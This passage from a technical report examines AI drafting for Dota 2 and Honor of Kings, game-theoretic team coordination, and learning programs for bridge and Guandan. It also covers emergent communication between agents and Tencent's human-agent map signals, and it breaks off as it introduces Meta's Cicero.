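| Honor of Kings, as counted by Li and colleagues | 113 | 1.56 × 10¹⁶ |
| Dota 2 in 2019 | 117 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
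| Dota 2 in November 2026 | 128 | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The full 2019 hero pool had about 4.6 billion times as many match-ups as the pool of 17. A computer that evaluated a million match-ups per second would need about 700 years to evaluate them all.

The search has to keep track of which heroes are banned, although bans add no entries to the table because a banned hero takes no part in the game. With 128 heroes, 14 bans and 10 picks, a draft has about 3 × 10³⁴ possible end points, even ignoring the order of the moves and which team made each ban. OpenAI's program seems to have avoided the issue. In the Reddit session hosted by nadipity, a user noticed that the initials of six heroes in the program's ban phase spelled OPENAI, and the team confirmed that this was a joke. This suggests that bans had no real part in its drafts.

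### Training with 80 heroes

A table is also useless if the network cannot play the heroes in it. To measure how much a larger pool slows learning, Berner and colleagues trained agents from scratch with pools of different sizes, then rated them all in games with only the five heroes of the smallest pool. With 80 heroes, learning was about 0.8 times as fast as with 17. They concluded that an agent with 80 heroes might reach Rerun's level with about 20% more training, though a speed of 0.8 means 25% more.

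With 80 heroes, each of the five test heroes appeared in only about one training game in eight, yet the agent learned to play them almost as fast. Much of early skill must therefore carry over from one hero to another, which makes sense for basics such as moving, killing creeps and attacking towers.

The test is weak evidence about the full game. It did not measure how well the agent played the other 75 heroes, and it covered only the early part of training, when those shared basics matter most. The pool also left out heroes who summon creatures or create illusions, according to team members in the Reddit session, and these are among the hardest to control. The runs were also noisy. The agent with only five heroes did very badly for its first 4,000 versions, probably because of some instability that nobody investigated.

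OpenAI's attempt to expand the main agent's pool before the match with OG went worse. Training had slowed little as the pool grew from 5 to 18 heroes, and the team expected the same for larger pools. But OpenAI (2019) reported that after several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the agent played the new ones at only about the 95th percentile of human players. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need better matchmaking, or that the new heroes might just need more time to catch up.

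The last explanation would reconcile the two results. In the 80-hero run, every hero started untrained, so each faced equally weak opponents. In the main run, each new hero had to start against heroes that the network had practised for months. OpenAI compared this to a person learning a new hero when everyone else has mastered theirs. But Tencent's failed attempt to train on random line-ups of 40 heroes, described in the last section, also began from scratch, so a late start cannot be the only difficulty.

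### Tree search in Honor of Kings

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Tencent's 40-hero system, which replaced the table with two small neural networks and a search over a tiny part of the possible drafts.

1. The trained agent played 30 million games against itself with varied line-ups.
2. A win-rate predictor learned from those games to estimate the chance of winning from the ten heroes alone.
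3. Two simple search programs drafted 10 million line-ups against each other, and the predictor scored each finished line-up.
4. A value network learned from these drafts to estimate the eventual score of an unfinished one.

In a real draft, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo. It repeatedly follows a promising sequence of picks and replies, adds one new position at the end, estimates its value with the value network, and uses the estimate to update the average for every position along the way. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising picks.

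Tencent compared this drafter with two simple ones over 1,000 matches each. It won 86% against random picks and 68% against a program that always took the available hero with the highest win rate. The second result matters more because that program already picks strong heroes, so the drafter's advantage comes from how heroes fit together and from planning for the opponent's replies. The system used this drafter in its matches against professionals, but Tencent did not test how many of those matches the system would have won without the drafter.

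Chen and colleagues, also working with Tencent, extended the method to 95 heroes in a program called JueWuDraft. They added a policy network, which suggests likely picks, as in AlphaZero. They also handled a rule of professional Honor of Kings, where a team cannot use the same hero twice in a series. A strong hero used in the first game is then unavailable for the third. JueWuDraft therefore adds up the predicted results of the current game and all later ones:

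$$z = \sum_{i \ge d} 2\,(\phi_i - 0.5)$$

where $d$ is the current game and $\phi_i$ is the predicted chance of winning game $i$.

This sum is only a proxy for the chance of winning the series. In a best-of-three, game win chances of 50%, 50% and 50% have the same sum as 90%, 30% and 30%, but the first set gives a 50% chance of winning the series and the second about 47%. Chen and colleagues tried to maximize the chance of winning the series directly, but the network did not learn reliably.

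JueWuDraft was trained and tested in two versions, with predictors based on 30 million games each. One used games between AI agents, and the other used games between human players in the top 5%. The table shows JueWuDraft's average predicted win rate. DraftArtist is an earlier program that uses tree search without the extra networks and considers one game at a time.

| Opponent | AI games | Human games |
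|---|---|---|
| Random picks, one game | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Hero with the highest win rate, one game | 67.9% | 60.0% |
| DraftArtist, one game | 54.8% | 52.5% |
| DraftArtist, best of three | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| DraftArtist, best of five | 60.1% | 54.7% |

The predictor that guided JueWuDraft also scored its drafts, and nobody played the games, so JueWuDraft gets credit when the predictor overrates its line-ups. Suppose 100 line-ups are all truly even, and the predictor's error on each is typically 3 points. The line-up that looks best will then have a predicted win rate of about 57.5%. A stronger search finds more real advantages but also more of these errors, and the two can't be told apart from the table. The edges of 2 to 5 points over DraftArtist could come partly or wholly from these errors.

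The draft also mattered much less in games between humans. Individual heroes' win rates ranged from 26.4% to 81.9% in the AI games, but only from 41.4% to 55.4% in the human games. Chen and colleagues suggest that similar agents playing each other enlarge the differences between heroes, while variety among human players obscures them. Whatever the cause, a drafter that learns from self-play probably overestimates how much a good draft will help against people.

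### Learning from human drafts

Other researchers have trained drafting tools on human games, which doesn't require an agent that can play. Chen and colleagues review the main approaches. In 2016, Summerville, Cook and Steenhuisen treated a Dota 2 draft as a sequence, like words in a sentence, and predicted the next pick. Their method predicts what people are likely to choose, which may not be what wins. In the first 109 games of The International 2026, for example, Hoodwink was the most popular hero, with 55 picks, but the teams that picked her won only 42% of the time. In 2017, Hanke and Chaimowicz searched past games for sets of heroes that often appeared together on winning teams or on opposite sides. This method uses game results, but it looks only one pick ahead.

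Professional teams now use such tools. *AI渗透电竞* (刘, 2026) reports that Team Liquid, which won The International in 2024, uses an "AI Draft Bot" to help assess bans and picks. The club develops its AI tools with the software company SAP, and its coaches have a dashboard with data from more than 190,000 official matches. The article gives no measure of how good the bot's advice is, and its main source is an SAP executive.

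Even 190,000 matches provide little data for this purpose, because most come from older versions of the game. A single game has 25 pairs of opposing heroes, so the 109 games that GosuGamers analyzed, all on one patch, can contain at most 2,725 different pairs. That is about a third of the 8,001 possible with 127 heroes. The other pairs never met, and most of those that did met only once or twice. Bans make the data even sparser, because the heroes that teams fear most are rarely played. For example, the tournament's first stage produced little direct evidence about its most feared hero, Treant Protector, beyond seven wins in eight games.

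### Bans, hidden plans and new patches

JueWuDraft does not handle bans, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. A search could treat a ban as another kind of move, though this would enlarge the search tree. A harder problem is that a ban's value depends on the opponent. Bounty Hunter won 73.3% of his 15 games at The International 2026, but rdy.gg's *The International 2026* notes that only a couple of teams picked him much and that one of them, Yandex, had built strategies around him. Banning him makes sense against Yandex but is probably a waste against most other teams. A single predictor for all teams cannot represent this difference, and Chen and colleagues list differences in team style as another unsolved problem.

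Both OpenAI's program and JueWuDraft also treat the draft as a game with no hidden information, but the plan behind a public pick may be hidden. Teams at The International used Hoodwink in two support roles, so an opponent who saw the pick could not be sure who would play her or where. Strategies that a team has prepared in private are hidden too. If hidden plans matter, the best way to draft may involve some randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors. OpenAI's program used minimax, which does not require varied choices, so a team that played it often could have learned its replies in advance.

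Rare line-ups and new heroes cause a related problem. Tencent's predictor receives only the identity of each hero, not a description of its abilities. It can still predict well for a new combination of familiar heroes if their strengths mostly add up, but it may miss a combination that is strong only because two unusual abilities work together. It has no information about a hero that was not in its training games. Describing heroes by their abilities could help with both problems, though the description would have to capture how abilities interact.

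Patches can change the value of familiar heroes in a day. Lone Druid was banned almost as often as Treant Protector at the Esports World Cup in July 2026, then lost much of his appeal after patch 7.41e, just before The International. Sniper, whom OpenAI Five valued highly within its small pool in 2019, was one of the 22 heroes nobody picked or banned in those 109 games. Patch 7.42 in November made larger changes. According to 2game.info, it weakened most damaging spells, moved two of each team's towers in the middle lane and stopped passive income from growing during the game. *Dota 2 Patch 7.42* (Adam, 2026) reports that it adjusted almost every hero, and *Dota 2 7.42* (CriticalPixel, 2026) reports that professionals already found the pace of the game different.

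After such a patch, training a new drafter is quick. JueWuDraft's networks for single games trained in about two hours on 2,400 processor cores and one GPU. Collecting new data takes longer. Chen and colleagues collected their 30 million human games in ten days, but that is possible only in a very popular game, and professionals may play the same heroes differently. Getting the data from self-play instead means first retraining the agent on the new patch. Tencent has used this approach to build a tool that estimates how a proposed change to a hero will affect win rates, which normally takes months of games on test servers. A studio can run such a tool before it releases a patch, but an outside team has to wait for the release.

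## What changes when teammates cannot see what each other sees?

Dota 2 teammates share vision, so OpenAI Five's copies rarely had to guess what a teammate knew, but partners in many card games do. In bridge, two pairs play against each other, and each player starts with 13 cards that only they can see. Guandan, a Chinese card game, is also played pair against pair, and each player holds 27 cards and tries to get rid of them. Partners are not allowed to tell each other what they hold. A bridge player with a strong hand can convey this only through a legal bid, which the opponents also hear.

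### What a plan agreed beforehand is worth

Teammates who cannot talk during play can still agree on a plan beforehand. For example, two teammates might each choose A or B without talking, while an opponent guesses a letter. The team wins if the teammates' letters match and the opponent guesses the other letter.

Suppose the teammates choose A with probabilities $x$ and $y$, each using their own dice. If the opponent guesses B, the team wins with probability $xy$. If the opponent guesses A, it wins with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$. An opponent who knows the team's habits picks the worse case for the team, so the team can count on only

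$$\min\{xy,\ (1-x)(1-y)\} \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The limit is 1/4 because the two chances multiply to $x(1-x)\cdot y(1-y)$, which never exceeds 1/16, so they cannot both be above 1/4. The teammates reach this limit by each choosing A half the time.

If the two teammates instead flip one coin before the game, out of the opponent's sight, and both choose A on heads and B on tails, they always match. The opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the team wins half its games. With five teammates, the team wins 1/32 of its games if each player randomizes separately, and still wins half if they share a coin.

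For teams with no shared coin, von Stengel and Koller (1997) defined the team-maxmin equilibrium in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. It is the best result the team can guarantee when its members randomize independently:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \min_{\sigma}\ u(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n,\sigma)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is teammate $i$'s policy, $\sigma$ is the opponents' strategy and $u$ is the team's expected payoff. When the team faces a single opponent, no Nash equilibrium is better for the team than this solution, but some can be far worse, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023). This is because a Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If it takes two heroes to destroy any tower and two are attacking a minor one, neither gains by leaving alone for a more valuable tower, though both would gain by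 going together.

Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, studied games with many moves and allowed the team various ways to coordinate. If the teammates can agree on a plan before play but cannot communicate during it, the best guarantee is the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\sim\mu}\big[u(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n,\sigma)\big]$$

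The team now chooses $\mu$, a probability distribution over complete plans for everyone. In the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) compares this to writing each plan on paper, sealing the plans in envelopes and drawing one envelope before the game. The teammates can make the draw without meeting by using a clock they can all see to seed the same random number generator. Celli and Gatti showed that in the worst case, the loss from not coordinating this way grows without limit as games get larger.

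Without the shared coin, the team's guarantee in the letter game also depends on who commits to a strategy first. The teammates can guarantee winning only 1/4 of their games if they commit first, but if the opponent commits first and guesses each letter half the time, they can both choose A and win half. With the coin, the team's guarantee is 1/2 in either order. The order never matters in a two-player zero-sum game, which is why an optimal strategy has a clear meaning there.

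### Why a team is not one player with a good memory

If teammates can talk privately during play, a team can be treated as a single player who makes all its moves, as Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022) point out in *Team Belief DAG*. Without private communication this fails, and Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a small game to show why in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*.

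One teammate learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then announces a bit aloud. The partner and the opponent both hear the announcement and both guess the secret. The team wins only if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a coin, whatever the announcement tells the partner, it also tells the opponent, and the team can guarantee only a 1/4 chance. With a coin, the teammates can use a code: on heads the announcement is true, and on tails it is false and the partner reverses it. The partner is then always right, the opponent can only guess, and the team wins half its games. (Bridge forbids this trick, since partners must disclose what their bids mean.)

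A single player making both of the team's moves would know the secret when announcing and would have to forget it before guessing. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall, who remembers everything it has seen and done, does equally well by randomizing at each decision or by choosing a complete plan at random at the start. A player with imperfect recall can do better by choosing the plan at the start, and the gap between 1/4 and 1/2 is an example.

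Private information within a team undermines the methods that find equilibria in two-player games. Fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) both rely on averaging many strategies. Averaging "both choose A" with "both choose B" gives a good team strategy, but the teammates need a shared coin flip to play it. If each teammate averages only its own choices, they flip separate coins and match only half the time.

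### How hard the computation is

For two players with perfect recall, the time needed to compute an equilibrium grows moderately with the size of the game. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard for teams whose members hold private information, so an algorithm that is fast on every game probably doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues showed that when two teams face each other, the team-maxmin value would probably remain hard to compute even if every NP problem could be solved instantly. The version in which teammates correlate their strategies would become easy under the same condition, so letting the team agree beforehand makes the problem easier as well as the team stronger.

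Another problem with independent randomization is that the best probabilities can be irrational numbers, even with two teammates and three possible payoffs (*Team-maxmin equilibrium*, 2016). Accepting any Nash equilibrium does not make the problem much easier. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding even an approximate one is as hard as it is in games where the players' interests can differ in any way. All of these are worst-case results, so they do not rule out good play in particular games.

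### The coordinator

Researchers can turn a team into a single player with perfect recall, called a coordinator, that chooses instructions for the team's players instead of moves. In a card game, the coordinator sees only what everyone on the team knows, such as the bids and the cards on the table. Because it can't see anyone's hand, it issues a prescription, which gives a move for every hand that the acting player might hold. The player then makes the move prescribed for their actual hand.

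Suppose the player holds a jack, queen or king, and the prescription is to bet with a king and check otherwise. If the player checks, the coordinator rules out the king. The coordinator's belief, the set of situations it still considers possible, shrinks as play goes on. The coordinator never sees private information, so it never has to forget any. The real team has no coordinator during play, so the teammates draw one of its complete plans before the game, and each then works out the prescriptions alone.

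Carminati and colleagues proved that the resulting two-player game, which they call the belief game, is equivalent to the original, so CFR works on it. The drawback is the number of prescriptions, which is $b^m$ for $b$ possible moves and $m$ possible hands. Two moves and three possible hands give 8 prescriptions. A bridge player has about 635 billion possible hands and 36 possible opening calls, so the number of prescriptions for the opening call alone has nearly a trillion digits.

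Zhang and colleagues reduced the cost with the team belief DAG, short for directed acyclic graph. The belief game is a tree in which the same belief appears again on every path of play that leads to it. The DAG stores each belief once and lets all those paths meet there. For each team, the number of connections in it is at most

$$|\mathcal{H}|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of positions in the original game and $k$ measures how much teammates' information differs. If all teammates know the same things, $k = 1$ and the team already has perfect recall. In the poker games below, two players team up against a third, and $k$ is twice the number of cards that a teammate could be holding. Carminati and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no method can avoid a cost that grows exponentially with $k$.

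The experiments compared the DAG with column generation, a relative of the double oracle method that starts from a few joint plans and repeatedly adds the best reply to the current solution. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card and there is one round of betting. Leduc poker adds a public card and a second round. The times are for solving each game to an accuracy of 0.0001.

| Game | Positions | $k$ | Positions in the belief game | Time with the DAG (building + solving) | Time with column generation |
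|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 618 million | 66 s + 32 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | too many to build | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 10 | 1.8 billion | 16 s + 5 s | 28 minutes |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, more betting | 1,299,005 | 4 | 178 million | 18 s + 25 s | over 6 hours |

The DAG handled the largest game in seconds but failed on one forty times smaller, so the difference in what teammates know mattered more than the length of the game. Column generation did well on exactly the games that the DAG handled badly. Carminati and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, but nobody has done so yet.

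Other groups have built similar conversions, including *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm* (2023) and *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024). Both cover a team facing a single opponent, so they don't apply to bridge or Guandan. Even with the DAG, two colluding pairs in ordinary Texas hold'em could have a $k$ of up to 2,652, a hundred times the value that ran out of memory above. Programs for full-size card games therefore learn from play, without the guarantees.

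### Bridge

A bridge deal begins with an auction, in which the pairs bid for the right to name the trump suit and promise to win a certain number of tricks. Bids also describe the bidder's hand through conventions. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart et al., 2020) reports that some partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on their conventions. Most learning programs handle only the auction. Their usual opponent is WBridge5, a free program that had won the World Computer Bridge Championship six times by 2018.

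Researchers measure the margin in International Match Points (IMPs) per deal. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong et al., 2019) considers even 0.1 IMPs per deal a considerable gain in strength. The table uses results collected in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024), which also presents the strongest of these programs. The ranges are standard errors.

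| Program | How it learned | IMPs per deal against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues, 2019 | Expert deals, then self-play | +0.25 |
| Gong and colleagues, 2019 | Self-play without human data | +0.41 ± 0.27 |
| Tian and colleagues, 2020 | Self-play, then joint changes to both partners' policies | +0.63 ± 0.22 |
| Lockhart and colleagues, 2020 | A million deals played by WBridge5, then further training | +0.85 |
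| *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline*, 2024 | Deals that follow human conventions, then reinforcement learning | +1.24 |

Self-play alone therefore roughly matched WBridge5 and perhaps slightly beat it, since Gong and colleagues' margin is only one and a half standard errors above zero. The two largest margins belong to programs that started from existing conventions. Those programs also differ from the others in their algorithms and computing power, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting from conventions. But there is good reason to expect an effect, because a new bid that shows, say, a long heart suit is useless until the partner understands it, and the partner has no reason to learn it until someone uses it. The two heroes at the minor tower had the same problem, and Tian and colleagues addressed it directly by changing both partners' policies at once.

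An earlier program, in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also did better than WBridge5, but in auctions of at most five bids with silent opponents. Silent opponents remove much of the difficulty, because signaling to a partner is less risky when no opponent can use the information or bid over it.

General-purpose methods are still far behind the specialized bidders. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) paired PPO with search and tested the resulting partnerships against WBridge5. They won only about 5% of deals and lost by an average of 1,253 to 1,412 points per deal. On bridge's scoring scale, losing one deal by 1,253 points is a loss of 15 IMPs. Partnerships that searched with evolved rules of thumb won 10% to 16% of deals but lost by more points, because some of them kept bidding for contracts they could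 not make.

### Guandan

In Guandan, the first player to run out of cards wins the hand for their team. The team moves up three levels if the partner finishes second, two if third and one if last, so players can gain a lot by helping their partners finish quickly. Before the next hand, the losers must give their highest cards to the winners, which is called tribute.

DanZero (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was the first reinforcement-learning program for Guandan. It played complete hands against itself to train a network that predicted the final result of each move, then chose the move with the best prediction. After 30 days on 160 CPUs and one GPU, it clearly beat eight programs built from hand-written rules, and Lu and colleagues judged it to be at human level. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2023) then added a stage of PPO, using the earlier network to handle the huge number of possible card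 combinations. They used hand-written rules for tribute.

Agents trained only to raise their own win rate may cooperate poorly, and *Mastering the Game of Guandan with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Regulating* (2024) tried to correct this by steering their behavior. *OpenGuanDan* (January 2026), a benchmark, tested the available programs against each other and against people. The learned programs played far better than the rule-based ones but were not superhuman.

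The strongest result so far came on November 30, 2026. In *Field-Time Transformers*, Fan and Farina (2026) trained a program purely by self-play over about 21 billion time steps. Their network keeps a separate history for each of the 15 card ranks, including the two jokers, and alternates between looking back along each history and comparing the ranks. OpenAI Five, by contrast, compressed the whole game so far into one LSTM memory. Separate histories suit a game in which a player must infer a partner's cards from what the partner has played or declined to play. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the same design beat an LSTM with over ten times as many parameters.

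Against DanZero, it won 72.7% of hands and gained an average of 1.53 levels per hand over 2,000 deals, each played twice with the sides swapped. To gain that much, it must have averaged about 2.5 levels per win, so both partners finished before either opponent in roughly half of its wins or more. Good teamwork would produce such finishes, but a pair of individually stronger players would also sometimes achieve them. The test covered single hands at the first level, without tribute, and DanZero is a four-year-old program trained on one GPU. Fan and Farina did not test their program against people.

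Fan and Farina also tried dou dizhu, the two-against-one card game, in which Sokota and colleagues had tested Ataraxos with each of the two partners acting separately on its own cards. Fan and Farina's program beat Ataraxos by 0.19 points per deal, even when Ataraxos searched before each move. An ordinary deal is worth 2 points to the player without a partner. So self-play alone has gone further in these two games than in bridge. One likely reason is that a player who sheds cards well helps even a partner who knows no conventions, whereas most bids in bridge mean little without a shared convention.

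### Five Dota 2 agents with different inputs

Suppose OpenAI had trained five separate networks together and shown each one only what its own hero could see. The convention described earlier, that the hero nearer to an enemy uses its stun first, would fail whenever the two heroes could not see each other. A hero who noticed enemies gathering for an ambush could warn its teammates only through its movements, such as a retreat. The others would have to learn what the retreat meant, as bridge partners learn what a bid means, and any enemy who saw it could learn its meaning too.

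Bad habits, such as grouping in one lane, would also be harder to unlearn, because one update would no longer change all five heroes at once.

OpenAI Five already had the problem of randomizing together, because its five copies of one network each sampled their own actions. OpenAI could have given all five the same secret random number at the start of every game, to serve as a shared coin flip. Five separate networks could use such a number only if they had learned together what it meant.

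Dota 2 is too large for the best team strategy to be computed, even with shared vision. But shared vision kept $k$ small, so OpenAI Five's problem stayed close to that of a single player with perfect recall. With separate views, a coordinator would need to prescribe an action for everything each hero might have seen so far.

These difficulties don't always prevent strong play. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents beat experienced human players under similar conditions, though each agent had only one teammate to track.

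## Can agents trained by self-play talk to each other and to people?

Human players share what they know by talking over headsets. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions without speech. No published system yet both plays a fast team game at a professional level and talks with its teammates. The closest attempts either exchange map signals instead of words, or speak but rely on hand-written rules to play.

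### What voice does for a human team

Suppose five heroes each deal 200 damage a second and face five enemies with 2,000 health each. If all five attack the same enemy, it dies after two seconds. If each attacks a different enemy, nobody dies for ten seconds. A player can therefore make the whole team stronger by naming one target.

Players also tell each other what they intend to do, so that two of them don't head for the same lane, and report what only one of them noticed, such as an enemy who has just left a lane. When they disagree, for instance about whether to attack Roshan or defend a tower, one player can announce a decision. Either plan usually fails if only half the team follows it, so deciding quickly can matter more than choosing the best plan.

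Talk can also do harm. SAP, which works with Team Liquid on its drafting tools, also uses the club's voice recordings to compare what players said before and during a fight with how the fight ended. According to 刘, the analysts look for vague instructions and for talk that breaks down under stress. Ludwig Wåhlberg, a former Dota 2 professional, said that players under pressure sometimes say things that are meaningless or even wrong.

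One of the club's teams had three Korean players, who sometimes switched to Korean at tense moments. Their Argentine and American teammates could not fully follow them. The team then took English lessons focused on slang and game terms, and later recordings contained much less Korean. SAP gives no percentages, and the drop in Korean does not show that the team won more.

### Why OpenAI Five could do without it

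The copies of OpenAI Five were nearly identical, so what one copy would do in a teammate's place was a good guide to what the teammate would do. Training could build that regularity into their play. If so, a message would tell a teammate little that it could not already work out.

The argument needs several premises, and most of them fail in other teams:

| Premise | Copies of OpenAI Five | Agents from separate training runs | Human teammates |
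|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates have the same information | Almost | Yes, if the game provides it | It is available, but each person watches only part of it |
| They choose actions by the same rule | Yes | No | No |
| They learned the same habits | Yes | Only by luck | Partly, from general knowledge of the game |
| Each can predict the others' choices | Mostly | Poorly at first | Roughly, with practice |

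The last premise is not fully true even of OpenAI Five, because its copies had no shared source of randomness and the pooling layer did not tell them what the others were about to do. When two lanes were equally good targets, a one-word message could have settled which to choose. OpenAI Five's wins are good evidence that identical agents can do without speech in a game with shared vision, but weak evidence about teams that include people.

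### Learning a private code

The simplest way to let agents talk is to add messages to their list of actions and train them as before. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) call this reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The sender has to try messages at random and see whether the team does better. This adds a step to the credit assignment problem, because a message affects the team's reward only through what the receiver does with it.

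A second approach treats the team as one large network during training, so that the listener's errors directly correct the speaker. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, did this with a model named CommNet. At each moment of play it works as follows:

1. Each agent's network turns its observation into a list of numbers, $h_0 = g(o)$.
2. The agent sends this list to its teammates.
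3. Each agent averages the lists it receives into one list, $c$.
4. A second network combines the agent's own list with $c$ to produce a new list, and the agents may repeat the exchange.
5. A last network turns the final list into probabilities over actions.

Every step is ordinary arithmetic, so the training algorithm can trace an error back through all of them. If agent B acted badly after receiving message $m$ from agent A, the correction to A's parameters $\theta_A$ is proportional to

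$$\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \theta_A} = \frac{\partial L_B}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_A}$$

where $L_B$ is B's training error. The first factor shows how B's error would change if the message were slightly different, and the second shows how A's parameters affect the message. A therefore learns in which direction to change its message, whereas a RIAL agent learns only whether things went well.

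CommNet's messages are lists of continuous numbers. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), which Foerster and Assael's group proposed as the alternative to RIAL, uses continuous messages during training and discrete ones during play. In training, it adds random noise to the message and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. In play, it sends 1 if the message is positive and 0 otherwise.

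The noise prepares the agents for this rounding. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a message of 0.5 changes sign 40% of the time, so the listener can't rely on it, while a message of 6 changes sign about once in 700 times. The speaker therefore learns to send large positive or negative values, which lose almost no information when rounded.

Both methods have been tested narrowly, on fully cooperative tasks with few agents, according to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022). They also need to pass corrections through every listener's network, which is impossible when the listener is a person.

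### Unused messages and unreadable ones

A message with no built-in meaning starts out as noise, so the listener does best to ignore it. The speaker then has no reason to send anything informative. Agents can stay in this state indefinitely, as with a new bid in bridge.

If a code does emerge, nothing in the reward favors one that people can read. With ten symbols and ten meanings, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair them up, and all of them work equally well for the agents that learned them. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which two agents had to exchange information. The agents earned nearly perfect rewards with most of the languages they invented, but people could not interpret these languages, and the agents did not build complex messages out of simpler parts. The languages became more human-like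 only as the researchers tightened restrictions on how the agents could communicate.

Researchers also need to find out whether agents use their messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, where a message depends on what the sender observed or is about to do, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. Most measures in the papers it reviewed captured only signaling.

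In simple two-player games, Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages predicted their own next actions but had no effect on the other agent. They attribute this to the task and the design of the network. For example, if the same layers compute both the message and the action, the two can vary together even if the other agent ignores the message.

Their own measure, the causal influence of communication, tests for listening by intervention. The researcher holds the situation fixed, substitutes each possible message $m$, and records the receiver's probabilities over its actions $a$. The influence is

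$$\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Suppose a teammate is equally likely to send "top" or "bottom", and the receiver goes to the named lane 90% of the time. The influence is then 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If the receiver picks a lane without regard to the message, the influence is zero.

Holding the situation fixed matters when measuring whether an agent listens to its teammate. If a teammate always truthfully announces which lane it will attack, the best reply might be to join the attack in half of all situations and go to the other lane in the rest. Averaged over many games, the receiver's choice of lane would look unrelated to the announcement, even though the announcement determined it every time. An earlier measure of listening averaged in this way and would have missed the effect.

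### Map signals in Honor of Kings

Tencent avoided the problem of invented codes by giving messages a fixed meaning. Honor of Kings players can already drag a signal button onto a small map to suggest a plan, such as killing the dragon. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, turned these signals into "meta-commands" that agents could also send and follow. A meta-command has three parts:

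$$\langle L,\ E,\ T \rangle$$

$L$ is one of 144 squares on the map, $E$ is what to do there, and $T$ is a time limit of 20 seconds. Human players complete about 80% of such plans within that time.

Gao and colleagues trained the system in three stages. First, a network learned from human games which commands people send in which situations. Next, they took Tencent's earlier self-play agent and trained it further to carry out commands. At each step it received its usual rewards plus a bonus for moving closer to the target,

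$$r^{\text{int}}_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is its distance from the square $L$. This stage took two days on 560 GPUs.

The third stage taught agents which commands to accept. Every 20 seconds, a network called the selector estimates the value of each available command, including the agent's own, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimate. The selector learned to make these estimates in self-play from the rewards that followed each command. Rewards after the agent arrived counted twice as much as those on the way. An agent may therefore follow a call to kill the dragon if it is nearby but not if it is defending a distant lane.

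An agent that accepts a person's command goes to the place the person chose, but its own network selects its actions there, and the person cannot override them.

Gao and colleagues tested the agents with 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. The opponents were always five copies of an agent that did not communicate. The players did not know which kind of agent their teammates were. The agents could not send commands to each other. The table shows how often the mixed teams won.

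| Human players on the team | Agents that ignore commands | Agents that pick commands at random | Agents with the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from the top 30% | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One from the top 1% | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two from the top 1% | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three from the top 1% | 8% | 3% | 18% |

The selector added 10 to 14 points in every line-up, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Obeying commands at random was worse than ignoring them, which shows that the gain came from choosing well which commands to obey. The mixed teams still mostly lost because the agents were much stronger players than the people.

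The agents accepted 73% of the commands sent by top-1% players and 61% of those sent by the weaker players. The top-1% players accepted 75% of each other's commands. Gao and colleagues conclude that the selector evaluates plans much as strong players do. Similar acceptance rates don't prove that agents and people accept the same commands, though in one scene the researchers examined, the agents' choices matched the players' rankings.

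This is the best evidence so far that communication improves a mixed team in a game like Dota 2. But the signals covered only plans tied to a place on the map, so neither side could explain a plan, ask a question or warn that an enemy had disappeared.

### Cicero: planning joined to language

The strongest example of an agent that talks in ordinary language is Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022. It exchanges typed messages with people to play Diplomacy, a slower game in which seven players compete for territory on a board. Each turn the players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises are not binding.

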